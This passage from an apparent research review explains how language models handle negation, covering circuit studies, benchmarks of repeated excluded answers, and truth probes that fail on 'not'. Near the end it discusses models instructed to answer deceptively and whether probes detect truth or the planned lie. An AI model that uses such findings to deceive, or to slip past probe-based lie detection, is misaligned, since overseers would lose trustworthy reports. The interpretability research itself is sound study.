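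The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the annotator saw 90 tokens per example (ten from each of nine layers) and needed only one match. The instructions ruled out speculative links, but in one of their worked examples "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing. A count of how often the annotator finds such words in the outputs from *affirmative* prompts would make the figure much easier to interpret. However, the matches peak at layer 14, the same layer where disabling attention does the most damage, and indiscriminate matching would not explain that peak.

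It is also unclear exactly where the model converts "not" and "gas" into "solid". Both are present at the position of "gas" by layer 4, and something like "solid" reaches the last position around layer 14. An MLP between those layers could do the conversion. Attention heads that map words to their antonyms, which earlier researchers had found in language models, could also do it. If the "not" vector made such a head attend to "gas", the head's output would favour "solid" only in negated prompts.

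In the last step, the model goes from "solid" to an actual answer. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each component contributed to the gap between the two answers, and how much that contribution changed when they switched from the affirmative to the negated prompt or disabled attention. MLPs tended to score high, especially those in about layers 17 to 25. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of these MLPs into features. For things that are "not gases at room temperature", one feature in layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". For operating systems that are "not open source", one in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

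These features look like ordinary features for metal and for Windows, not for negation, and the MLPs contribute them more strongly when the prompt is negated. This part of the account also rests on few cases. Zhou and colleagues examined about 20 prompts, with roughly 50 features each, and found only 13 interpretable features that raised suitable answers, across 8 prompts. For the other prompts, either the features weren't interpretable or the effect lay in the part of the MLP's output that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

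The four steps don't have equal support. The intervention at layer 14 is solid evidence that attention there carries something the model needs for negated prompts. The claim that this is a state for "not Y" is based on the logit lens and the annotator, and the final step is based on a handful of examples.

### Late attention that favours "frog"

Llama-3.1-8B can work out that "not gas" suggests "solid", but it gets only half of the negated prompts right. Interference from later attention heads seems to be part of the reason. Attention around layer 14 helps, but Zhou and colleagues found that disabling heads around layer 17 raised accuracy on negated prompts. They call these shortcut heads, because the heads appear to promote words that often occur with "amphibian", whether or not "not" comes before it.

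They tested this on all six models by disabling all attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Disabling it from layer 17 of 32 raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. Mistral's rose from 45.2 to 65.9 percent, and the other four models reached between 64.2 and 68.7 percent. The best starting layer was always past the midpoint of the network, and by that point accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to its normal level.

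Reading an answer from a middle layer with the logit lens, which skips the later layers, also helped, but less than disabling attention did. Llama-3.1 reached only 53.6 percent this way. The difference makes sense if the late MLPs are needed to turn "solid" into "metal", since the logit lens skips them and disabling attention does not.

Zhou and colleagues report the best layer for each model, judged on the same prompts, which slightly inflates these gains. More importantly, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortcut that overrides a mechanism that handles negation correctly. The experiment supports this explanation for the prompts that the intervention corrected. In the others, the model may have lacked a fact, or its negated state may have been too weak to determine the answer even without competition from late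 attention.

An accuracy near 50 percent could also mean that the models were guessing. To check this, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy at successive stages of OLMo 2's pre-training. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then recovered and levelled off. A model that was guessing would stay near 50 percent, so the early drop points to a systematic bias towards the affirmative answer. The model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage.

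The OLMo 2 result loosely resembles what Zhang and colleagues found when they compared models of different sizes. In both cases, models seem to learn that "frog" goes with "amphibian" before they learn to let "not" override the association. The OLMo 2 result doesn't show that the shortcut heads themselves formed when accuracy fell. But that order does fit the way these models learn, because associating amphibians with frogs helps to predict the next word in most text that mentions amphibians, and sentences that exclude amphibians are much rarer.

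### Evidence from other models

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, ran a similar search in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. They built 12,000 pairs of sentences and compared the probability of the same target word after the affirmative and the negated version:

score = log P(target after affirmative) − log P(target after negated)

They count a positive score as a failure, which is debatable. If the target is "Paris", a model that takes account of "not" should make it less probable after "The capital of France is not", and the score should be positive. Their 100 percent failure rate on sentences about capitals could therefore mean that GPT-2 reacted to the negation every time.

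The interventions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Al Mofael and colleagues used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and found that a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 had the largest effect on the score. Switching off these heads in the negated sentence raised the score. The affirmative sentence was unchanged, so the target must have become less probable after the negation. The score rose even further when they gave these heads their activations from the affirmative sentence. But if the heads carried an affirmative reading that favours the target, restoring that reading should have made the target more probable and lowered the score.

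Switching off random heads had little effect, so the identified heads seem to matter for these sentences, but what they contribute is uncertain. On 360 pairs from an outside benchmark, switching off the identified heads moved the average score in the opposite direction, from 0.762 to 0.755, which corresponds to a change of less than one percent in the target's probability. The results agree with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that attention in the middle of the network matters for negation, but they don't favour either construction or suppression.

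*How Language Models Compute Negation* fits the Llama results better. It examines pairs of plain and negated factual statements in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, and finds that the models first merge the negation with information about the relation (in "The capital of France is not", the relation would be "capital of"), then carry the result to the last position in the middle-to-late layers. It finds no separate mechanism at the end that flips the answer. The order is the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where "not" combines with the phrase it negates before anything reaches the last position.

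The study also found that the negation makes later layers attend less to the subject, which would be "France" in this example. Zhou and colleagues' annotator could easily have missed this kind of suppression. If an attention head stops attending to "France", it carries over less support for "Paris" rather than pushing "Paris" down, so the annotator would find no suppressed word among the lowest logits. The 30 percent figure may therefore understate how much the models rely on suppression in this broader sense.

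### Beyond the word "not"

Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not", "no" and "cannot". They left out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody", as well as prompts that forbid the model to do something. A model might handle each of these forms separately, in which case "a representation of negation" would be too broad a term for what they found.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, provide some evidence that the state is more general. They took pairs of sentences like "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", and averaged the difference in activations at a single position, usually the verb or the end of the sentence, to get a direction. They then added or subtracted this direction while a model translated other sentences. With English sentences, this added a negation to Llama-3.1-8B's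 translation in 94.9 percent of cases and removed one in 91.0 percent. A case counted only if an automatic comparison of the wording indicated that the rest of the sentence had kept its meaning. Random directions of the same length almost never added a negation and removed one in at most 8 percent of cases.

A direction taken from English sentences also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese ones, so it probably doesn't just record the English word "not", especially since French splits its negation into two words around the verb. In 44 cases, models had translated a negated Chinese sentence using a word like "unwilling" instead of a separate negating word. Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2 percent of these cases.

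In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues also found a single autoencoder feature in layer 13 that could add or remove negation in more than 80 percent of English cases, but it removed negation from only 57.1 percent of the Vietnamese sentences. The feature is more active on the words in a negated context than on the negating word. The attention around layer 14 may therefore be able to pick up this information, although nobody has tested this directly.

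Translation is easier than the amphibian question, however, because the model only has to carry the negation from one language to the other, without working out which animals remain once amphibians are excluded. These experiments are strong evidence that models have a "not" component and use it, but they don't show whether models build a state for "not an amphibian" as a whole.

In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues use made-up words to remove the influence of familiar associations. A made-up category has no familiar associated word, such as "frog", that a shortcut could promote, so the model has to rely on the negation itself. In Gemma-2-27B, they found a small set of features in layer 10 that were active for "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". The response to "fail" suggests that these features represent something more abstract than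 the word "not". Intervening on them could invert the model's logical conclusion, and removing features from earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40 percent.

GPT-2 Small performed close to chance on the logic tasks and seemed to rely on which words were present, regardless of how they combined. This is compatible with the strong effects of negation that Al Mofael and colleagues measured in the same model, because "not" can change the probability of "Paris" without the model making any logical inference from it.

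## Why models repeat an answer they were asked to exclude

A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" often also answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", even though any other city would be correct. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and traced the computation that determines whether the model answers "Madrid" or an alternative such as "Paris".

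The questions came from six existing benchmarks. Two test general knowledge, two test reasoning about fictional people, and two ask about images. A program then added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, screened the negated questions for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the whole question, which left 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions.

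Yoon and colleagues score a model in three stages. They keep the plain questions that it answers correctly, count how often its answer changes when those questions are negated, and then check whether the new answer is at least the right kind of thing. If a question asks for a city, for example, the last check would accept "Paris" but not "paella".

| Model | Plain questions right (%) | Answer changed (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) |
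|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

Even the best model repeats its original answer more than a third of the time. When models do change their answer, they nearly always pick a sensible one. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers, including its own. In a check on Gemma's answers, Luna agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98 percent of the decisions about repetition.

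A model can avoid an excluded answer more easily if it first writes "the capital is Madrid, so I need another city". The open models answered straight after the prompt, always choosing the most probable token. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether reasoning was on for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Written reasoning could make a large difference. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of task that models can manage has grown about twice as fast since GPT-4 with written reasoning as without it. We therefore can't tell from the 48.0 and 60.3 percent how these two models do when they reason first.

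Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an excluded answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied between models. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models also changed their answer less often when the answer they had to exclude was the one they gave most often under negation for that type of question. This second pattern may be partly circular, because an answer that a model keeps repeating can become its most frequent answer for that reason alone.

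### The negation signal

Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" affects the answer, mostly in Gemma 3 12B, on questions where it gave a suitable alternative. They patched the information that attention carries from one group of tokens to another, and measured how far this returned the balance between "Madrid" and "Paris" to its level on the same question without "not". The direct route from "not" to the last position accounted for only 1.3 percent of the difference. The route from "not" to the words "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 accounted for 15.1 percent, and the route from those words to the last position in layers 22 to 25 accounted for 21.9 percent.

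At the last position, negation moves the activation in much the same direction whatever the question is about. In layer 22, the changes for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change, where 1 means the same direction. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted the mean change from the activation at various strengths, Gemma went back to its original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. Subtracting exactly the mean change in layer 24 gave 41.8 percent, against 4.6 percent without the intervention. The attention and MLP outputs in later layers also moved back towards their values on the plain question. So Gemma uses this signal, which is something like an instruction to later layers to change the usual answer. It can't be a representation of "Paris", because it is so similar across questions about cities,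 sports and colours.

The evidence is much weaker outside the Gemma family. The same test in layer 24 had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B (19.6 to 19.7 percent) and took Qwen3.5 9B from 1.1 to 11.6 percent. Layer 24 was not the best layer for either model. In a follow-up on factual questions, subtracting the signal from earlier layers throughout the answer moved the balance 21.0 percent of the way back in Llama, but only 5.0 percent in Qwen.

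### Less support for "Madrid", more for "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues describe three changes in the later layers. First, some attention heads attend less to "Spain" and so add less support for "Madrid". Second, other heads attend more to "the capital of", which favours cities in general. For example, in a question about colour, the logit lens showed one of these heads raising "color", "colour" and "pigment". Third, certain MLP neurons (single numbers inside an MLP that switch on for particular inputs) promote particular candidates. These tend to be similar whichever answer the question excludes, so a model can come to have a stock alternative.

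Resetting five attention heads to their values on the plain question moved the balance 21.4 percent of the way back to the original answer. Resetting 256 neurons moved it 24.7 percent, and resetting both moved it 35.2 percent. Resetting random heads and neurons had little effect.

The three roles are less distinct than this description suggests. Restoring only what one of the retrieval heads brings from "Spain" made the original answer just 14 percent more probable. Doubling the change in the neurons made the original answer nearly 4,000 times less probable, but it also made the alternative about three times less probable. In that test, the neurons that supposedly promote "Paris" helped it mainly by making "Madrid" even less probable. Removing one of the category heads made the original answer about four times more probable and the alternative less probable. If that head supported all cities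 equally, removing it should have made both answers less probable.

The team also used distributed alignment search to find two small subspaces of the activation at the last position. Swapping the contents of the first changes the kind of answer, for instance from a city to a sport, and swapping the contents of the second changes which city the model prefers. They fitted both on plain questions only, so the distinction between them doesn't come from the negated prompts. Negation left the first subspace largely unchanged. In the second, it moved the activation in a similar direction for all questions of a given kind, and that direction favoured the model's most frequent answer under negation. The direction mostly didn't depend on which city was excluded, although it should have if Gemma had worked out "any city except Madrid". This result also supports the idea of a favourite answer without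 relying on the possibly circular comparison of change rates.

### When the correction falls short

The mechanism can fail in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that negation always lowers the original answer's logit by 4 and raises the logit for "Paris" by 2.

| Negated question | Original answer | Main rival | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain, fairly confident | Madrid: 9 → 5 | Paris: 4 → 6 | Paris |
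| Capital of Spain, very confident | Madrid: 12 → 8 | Paris: 4 → 6 | Madrid |
| Capital of France, fairly confident | Paris: 9 → 7 | London: 4 → 4 | Paris |

In the second row the suppression is too weak, and in the third the model promotes the very answer it should exclude.

The internal measurements fit the first kind of failure. The attention of one of Gemma's retrieval heads to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent in successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when Gemma repeated its answer. The researchers then strengthened the correction in 606 cases of repetition. Removing what five heads brought from "Spain" changed only 5.1 percent of the answers, doubling the neurons' response changed 41.4 percent, and doing both changed 42.4 percent.

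These results support the claim that the correction is too weak, but they don't explain why confident answers are harder to overturn. If the retrieval heads were responsible, they should support the original answer more strongly in the cases that later fail. Yoon and colleagues tested four models and found this in none of them. In Gemma 3 4B, the support was weaker in those cases.

### Training a larger correction

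Yoon and colleagues also propose a training method that demands a larger correction when the model was more confident. It starts from the way the model's logits already respond to negation and exaggerates that response:

target logits = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits)

With β = 1, the target matches the model's current predictions. The method uses the smallest β, up to a cap of 20, that makes another token lead the original by as much as the original led on the plain question. If "Madrid" led by 4 on the plain question, another token must lead it by 4 in the target. Training then moves the model's predictions towards the target, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

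Training Gemma 3 12B on one of the general-knowledge benchmarks raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58.1 to 96.6 percent on that benchmark, and from 46.9 to 85.0 percent on the other five. More than 97 percent of the new answers were of the right kind. The average score on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7.

Other training methods changed about as many answers but had drawbacks. After fine-tuning on a sampled alternative, the model gave the same answer to about 92 percent of questions of a given type. Two methods that make the original answer less likely changed nearly every answer on the training benchmark, but only 54 percent of the new answers from one and 43 percent from the other were of the right kind.

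Yoon and colleagues report that their method raised the change rate to 40.2 percent when the excluded answer was the model's favourite and to 67.1 percent when it wasn't. These figures are inconsistent with an overall rate of 85 or 96.6 percent, because no mixture of the two groups can exceed 67.1 percent. It is therefore unclear how much the method helps with stock alternatives.

The method's success shows that "not" mostly shifts the model's output in the right direction, because amplifying that shift produces suitable answers even on benchmarks outside the training data. It isn't evidence for the role of the particular heads and neurons, since the method works only on output logits.

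### Excluding a fact and excluding a category

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a workshop study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found the same route from "not" through "the capital of" to the last position in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and the same reduced attention to "Spain". It attributes the models' fragility to the number of changes that negation has to make along the pathway for recalling a fact, with limited access to the negation signal a less likely cause.

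Yoon's negation signal appears before the late heads bring over support for "Madrid", so it changes the recall itself. This is consistent with the workshop study, which found no sign of a late switch. The agreement is encouraging, but it would be more so if the studies hadn't both relied on Gemma 3.

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that construction matters more than suppression is harder to reconcile with the other findings. The difference probably comes partly from the prompts. "Not gas" narrows the possibilities to solids and liquids, so a state representing it is useful. A state for "not the capital of Spain" would be less helpful in choosing an answer, because it rules out only one city. "Not gas" also names the excluded item, whereas the model has to recall "Madrid" before it can exclude it.

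The two accounts may also partly overlap. Zhou and colleagues interpret the model's promotion of "America" for "not in Asia" as constructing a concept, but "America" could equally be a stock alternative among continents. One could distinguish these by negating each member of a category in turn and checking whether the promoted concept changes. If "not in America" promoted "Asia" or "Europe", the promoted concept would depend on the excluded one. The published examples don't settle this, because each comes from a different category.

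Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to attention heads in late layers that promote the usual answer regardless of "not", while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a correction that is too weak. These explanations are also compatible. Each logit is a sum of contributions, so the model repeats the original answer whenever support for it outweighs the correction, either because the support is too strong or because the correction is too weak.

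### How people process "not"

Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they say first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. There is good evidence for the first step. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 78 people read phrases such as "not good" and rated them by moving a mouse cursor along a scale from "bad" to "good". The cursor first moved towards "good", about half a second after the adjective appeared, and turned towards "bad" only from 700 milliseconds. The final ratings were less negative than those for "bad" without negation.

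Zuanazzi and colleagues found similar evidence in brain recordings. A classifier could still identify the adjective after "not", but less accurately, so they concluded that negation weakens the representation of a word without turning it into its opposite. Zhou and colleagues cite this study in support of construction, although its results look more like suppression.

*Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* (Beltrán, Liu and de Vega, 2021) documents that people suppress what they negate. After reading that Maria bakes bread but no cookies, people are slower to recognise the word "cookies" than "bread". Suppression therefore can't be what separates models from people, but its timing may be. In several experiments, the negated word was as available as any other at first and became less so after about a second, whereas Gemma weakens the heads that retrieve "Madrid" before they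 have retrieved it. Beltrán and colleagues point out that "suppression" is the wrong word unless the concept was active to begin with, and they cite studies in which a suitable context let people skip that initial activation.

The more important claim is that people use the excluded answer to choose another. *Grasping the Alternative* reports an eye-tracking experiment that comes close to testing this. Adults shown two objects looked first at the one the sentence ruled out and then at the other. But ruling out one of two objects leaves only one answer, whereas the question about Spain leaves thousands of cities. Yoon and colleagues didn't put their questions to people, so nobody knows how often people would give the excluded answer by mistake, or whether they too would keep saying "Paris".

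### Is it a fair question?

People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) uses "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" to show how little a negative statement usually tells us, and notes that speakers mostly use negation to deny something that someone has suggested or might believe. Abrusán's *A Semantic Analysis of Negative Islands with Manner Questions* builds on a theory that a question presupposes a single most informative true answer. "Who didn't John invite to the party?" is fine because one can list the people. The complete answer to the question about Spain would be a list of everything except Madrid.

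A model might therefore treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. Screening the benchmark didn't address this, because the instructions told the judge not to reject questions for being unusual. The link with confidence is also consistent with this explanation, because the surer a model is that Madrid is the capital, the more likely it becomes that the question was mistyped. People also do worse with unnatural negation. *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* describes an experiment in which readers' brains reacted to a wrong word about as strongly in plausible negative sentences as in affirmative ones, but not in implausible negative sentences. Ettinger found a similar pattern in BERT, which handled the sentence about smokers but not the one about robins.

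Still, oddness probably isn't the whole explanation. A model's favourites seem to affect which answers it repeats, but having "Paris" as its favourite city has no bearing on whether the user made a typing error. One of the six benchmarks also contains questions like "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?", which resemble Abrusán's acceptable example. Claude Sonnet 5 changed only 34.9 percent of its answers on that benchmark, its lowest rate on any of the six, though these questions also take several steps of reasoning.

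A request such as "Name a city that isn't the capital of Spain" would be a better test, because the exclusion is clearly deliberate. Yoon and colleagues built an instruction-based variant of their questions, labelled "incorrect option", but removed it from the final benchmark.

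## How negation affects a model's representation of truth

Adding "not" to "The city of Paris is in France" makes a true statement false without changing the other words. Researchers therefore use negation to test probes that supposedly detect truth. A probe that has only learned that "Paris" and "France" go together will score both sentences alike and get one of them wrong.

Researchers use these probes to look for a truth direction, along which the activations for true and false statements separate. Negated statements also help to distinguish truth from likelihood. In Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the text. In the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

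Truth probes also provide evidence about negation. A model has to combine "not" with a fact to tell whether a negated statement is true. If its activations separate true negated statements from false ones across many topics, it has probably done so.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe, a small neural network trained only on affirmative statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this probe and a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. Both failed to generalise in basic ways, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing "not". The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to the online summary *still no lie detector for llms*. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned something that merely correlates with truth. They also argued,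 on conceptual grounds, that such methods would probably fail to measure a model's beliefs even if the model had any.

Marks and Tegmark responded by changing the training data. Suppose the activations encode both whether a statement is true and whether its terms are closely associated, as "Paris" and "France" are because they often occur together. These two features coincide in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on these statements can't distinguish them. The features have opposite values in negated statements, so a probe trained on both kinds of statement can't rely on association.

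Probes trained this way on cities did better on other topics, mostly because they now worked on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers also beat training on "larger than" alone. Adjusting to the word "not" could explain the first improvement but not the second, because none of the statements about numbers contains "not".

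The effect on steering was less consistent. Adding negated statements to the training data raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction on Llama 2 13B from 77 to 85 percent. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones reduced the effect from 71 to 26 percent, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

### A truth direction that reverses under negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with a formula. They took activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B at the last token of each statement, and approximated them as:

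activation ≈ mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The mean is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. The vectors t_G and t_P minimise the squared error of the approximation.

Bürger and colleagues call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive one. Four statements show what t_P tracks:

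| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column depends only on the country, so t_P tracks whether the statement *would* be true without "not". This is very close to Marks and Tegmark's "close association". A model that ignored "not" could have t_P but could not have t_G. The formula has no separate term for polarity because the means already account for it.

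Now train a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements only. For these p is always +1, so true and false statements differ along t_G + t_P and the probe points that way. Subtract the mean from a new statement's activation, and its score is:

score = (t_G + t_P) · (τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P)

If the two directions are at right angles, this simplifies to:

affirmative score = τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

negated score = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

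where |t_G| is the length of t_G. The probe always works on affirmative statements, but on negated ones the result depends on which direction is longer, as these invented lengths illustrate:

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Score of a true affirmative statement | Score of a true negated statement | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | reversed |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | no better than chance |
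| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | correct |

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. The negated scores don't even require right angles, because the cross terms cancel.

Bürger and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each direction separates true statements from false ones. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. On topics not used to fit the directions, t_G scored close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

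Bürger and colleagues found no important third direction when they tested statements joined by "and" or "or" and German translations, and five other models gave similar results. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not t_P. The researchers take this to mean that the model sometimes treats a statement as neither affirmative nor negated. The result also fits the association reading, since the two numbers are not commonly associated with each other.

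### The same model at different layers

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) instead trained a probe at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each probe on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on the negated versions.

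The results match all three rows of the invented table at different layers. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for only about 0.1. These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the formula, so the formula predicts a reversal. At layer 12, the two shares were about equal, at 0.33 each. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more of the variation than t_P, whose share was declining. In the middle layers, the probes also worked on negated statements.

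Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a stage of processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues correctly described the layer they examined, but it happened to be one where the two directions were about equally strong. A few layers earlier or later, one direction dominates.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false affirmative statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were then at right angles, and finally the same. The formula also predicts this. True and false statements separate along t_G + t_P when affirmative and along t_G − t_P when negated. The dot product of these two vectors is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which goes from negative through zero to positive as t_G becomes longer than t_P.

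The early probes separate true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. A probe that detected only polarity would give all affirmative statements about the same score, so Poulis and colleagues can't be quite right that the early probes mainly capture polarity. The association between city and country explains both this success and the reversal.

The early reversal occurs even though "not" is detectable. In the base version of the same model, Zhou and colleagues could detect negation at the end of the negated phrase by layer 4. Middle-layer probes by Nguyen and colleagues identified polarity perfectly, and probes trained in one language mostly worked in others. So for several layers, "not" is readable while the activations at the end of the sentence still separate statements mostly as if the word weren't there. This changes at about the depth where Zhou and colleagues found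 attention carrying the negated concept forward, though their prompts were different. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes on the final token, so the correct truth value might be present in earlier layers at another position or in a non-linear form.

A direction that handles "not" can still work less well on other kinds of statements. Probes trained on simple facts about cities did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The model has to count to judge these statements. Probes trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.82, which suggests that the model partly succeeds.

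### More capable models

Levinstein and Herrmann's result could be due to the probe or the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the model in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using one layer from each of eight Llama models.

| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised |
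|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models, which supports the researchers' view. On a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, probes trained and tested on affirmative statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes therefore weren't creating a truth direction themselves.

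However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. Their choice of layers also complicates the comparison between models. For Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version, they used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P in balance. Probes a few layers later might have generalised to more topics. Some of the apparent difference in capability could therefore be a difference in the layer at which generalisation appears. Separating the two would require comparing all layers of all eight models.

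### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

If a probe reacts to "not", it might be reacting to the presence of an extra word. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested this by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Their statements were not plain facts but pairs of a harmful claim and a safe one, such as a stereotype and its denial. They followed each statement with "Yes" and with "No", and trained a version of Burns's probe to give all four texts a score between 0 and 1. One of their measures is a contradiction index:

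index = safe Yes × harmful Yes + safe No × harmful No

In one of their illustrations, the "Yes" scores are 0.92 for the safe claim and 0.14 for the harmful one. If the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the probe accepts both claims and the index rises to 0.77.

In the larger of the 16 models, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average. Switching to a dataset that also contained freely reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. The marker worsened scores only in the models whose activations had separated the claims well.

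A probe couldn't have achieved the original separation by spotting "not", because the word appears in 52.8 percent of the harmful statements and 47.5 percent of the safe ones. The models' activations must reflect how "not" affects the rest of the sentence. This supports the factual studies only indirectly, because "harmful" and "false" are different properties, and because Sadiekh and colleagues analysed only layers where the probe already partly separated the claims.

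### Instructions to judge or to deceive

The studies of factual statements described so far mostly gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. The truth directions from these prompts were almost at right angles to those from bare statements for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and". The directions were similar across different wordings of the request, including ones that asked for "True/False" or "Yes/No".

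The request also made some probes more general. Probes trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on bare factual statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the model was asked to judge correctness. A nonsense sentence of the same length as the question did not produce this improvement and moved the direction less. The question without "Answer:" left the direction close to that for bare statements, so the question alone isn't enough to move it far. A plausible explanation is that the activation at "Answer:" contains a judgement the model is about to report, whereas the activation after a bare statement doesn't need to contain one.

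*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) tested models that were told to assess statements honestly, to assess them incorrectly, or simply to assess them. Negation made the instruction to answer incorrectly harder to follow. When simply told to assess the statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97.3 percent of affirmative statements and 93.6 percent of negated ones correctly. When told to answer incorrectly, it still judged 32.4 percent of negated statements correctly, but only 10.3 percent of affirmative ones. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the figures were 44.4 and 15.9 percent. A dishonest answer to a negated statement requires two reversals, and the models seem to miss one of them fairly often.

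In Llama, the instruction to deceive changed the pattern of active autoencoder features most sharply in about layers 10 to 16, while the honest and neutral instructions produced nearly identical patterns. Linear probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" under all three instructions. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts intact and that later layers reverse the answer. But they trained the probes to predict the instructed answer, separately for each instruction. When a model nearly always gives the opposite of the truth, a probe that detects the truth and one that detects the planned lie make nearly opposite predictions, so flipping the sign of one gives almost the same result as the other. They also made no interventions, so the facts might survive unchanged or the truth direction itself might have reversed.

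### How "not" combines with a fact

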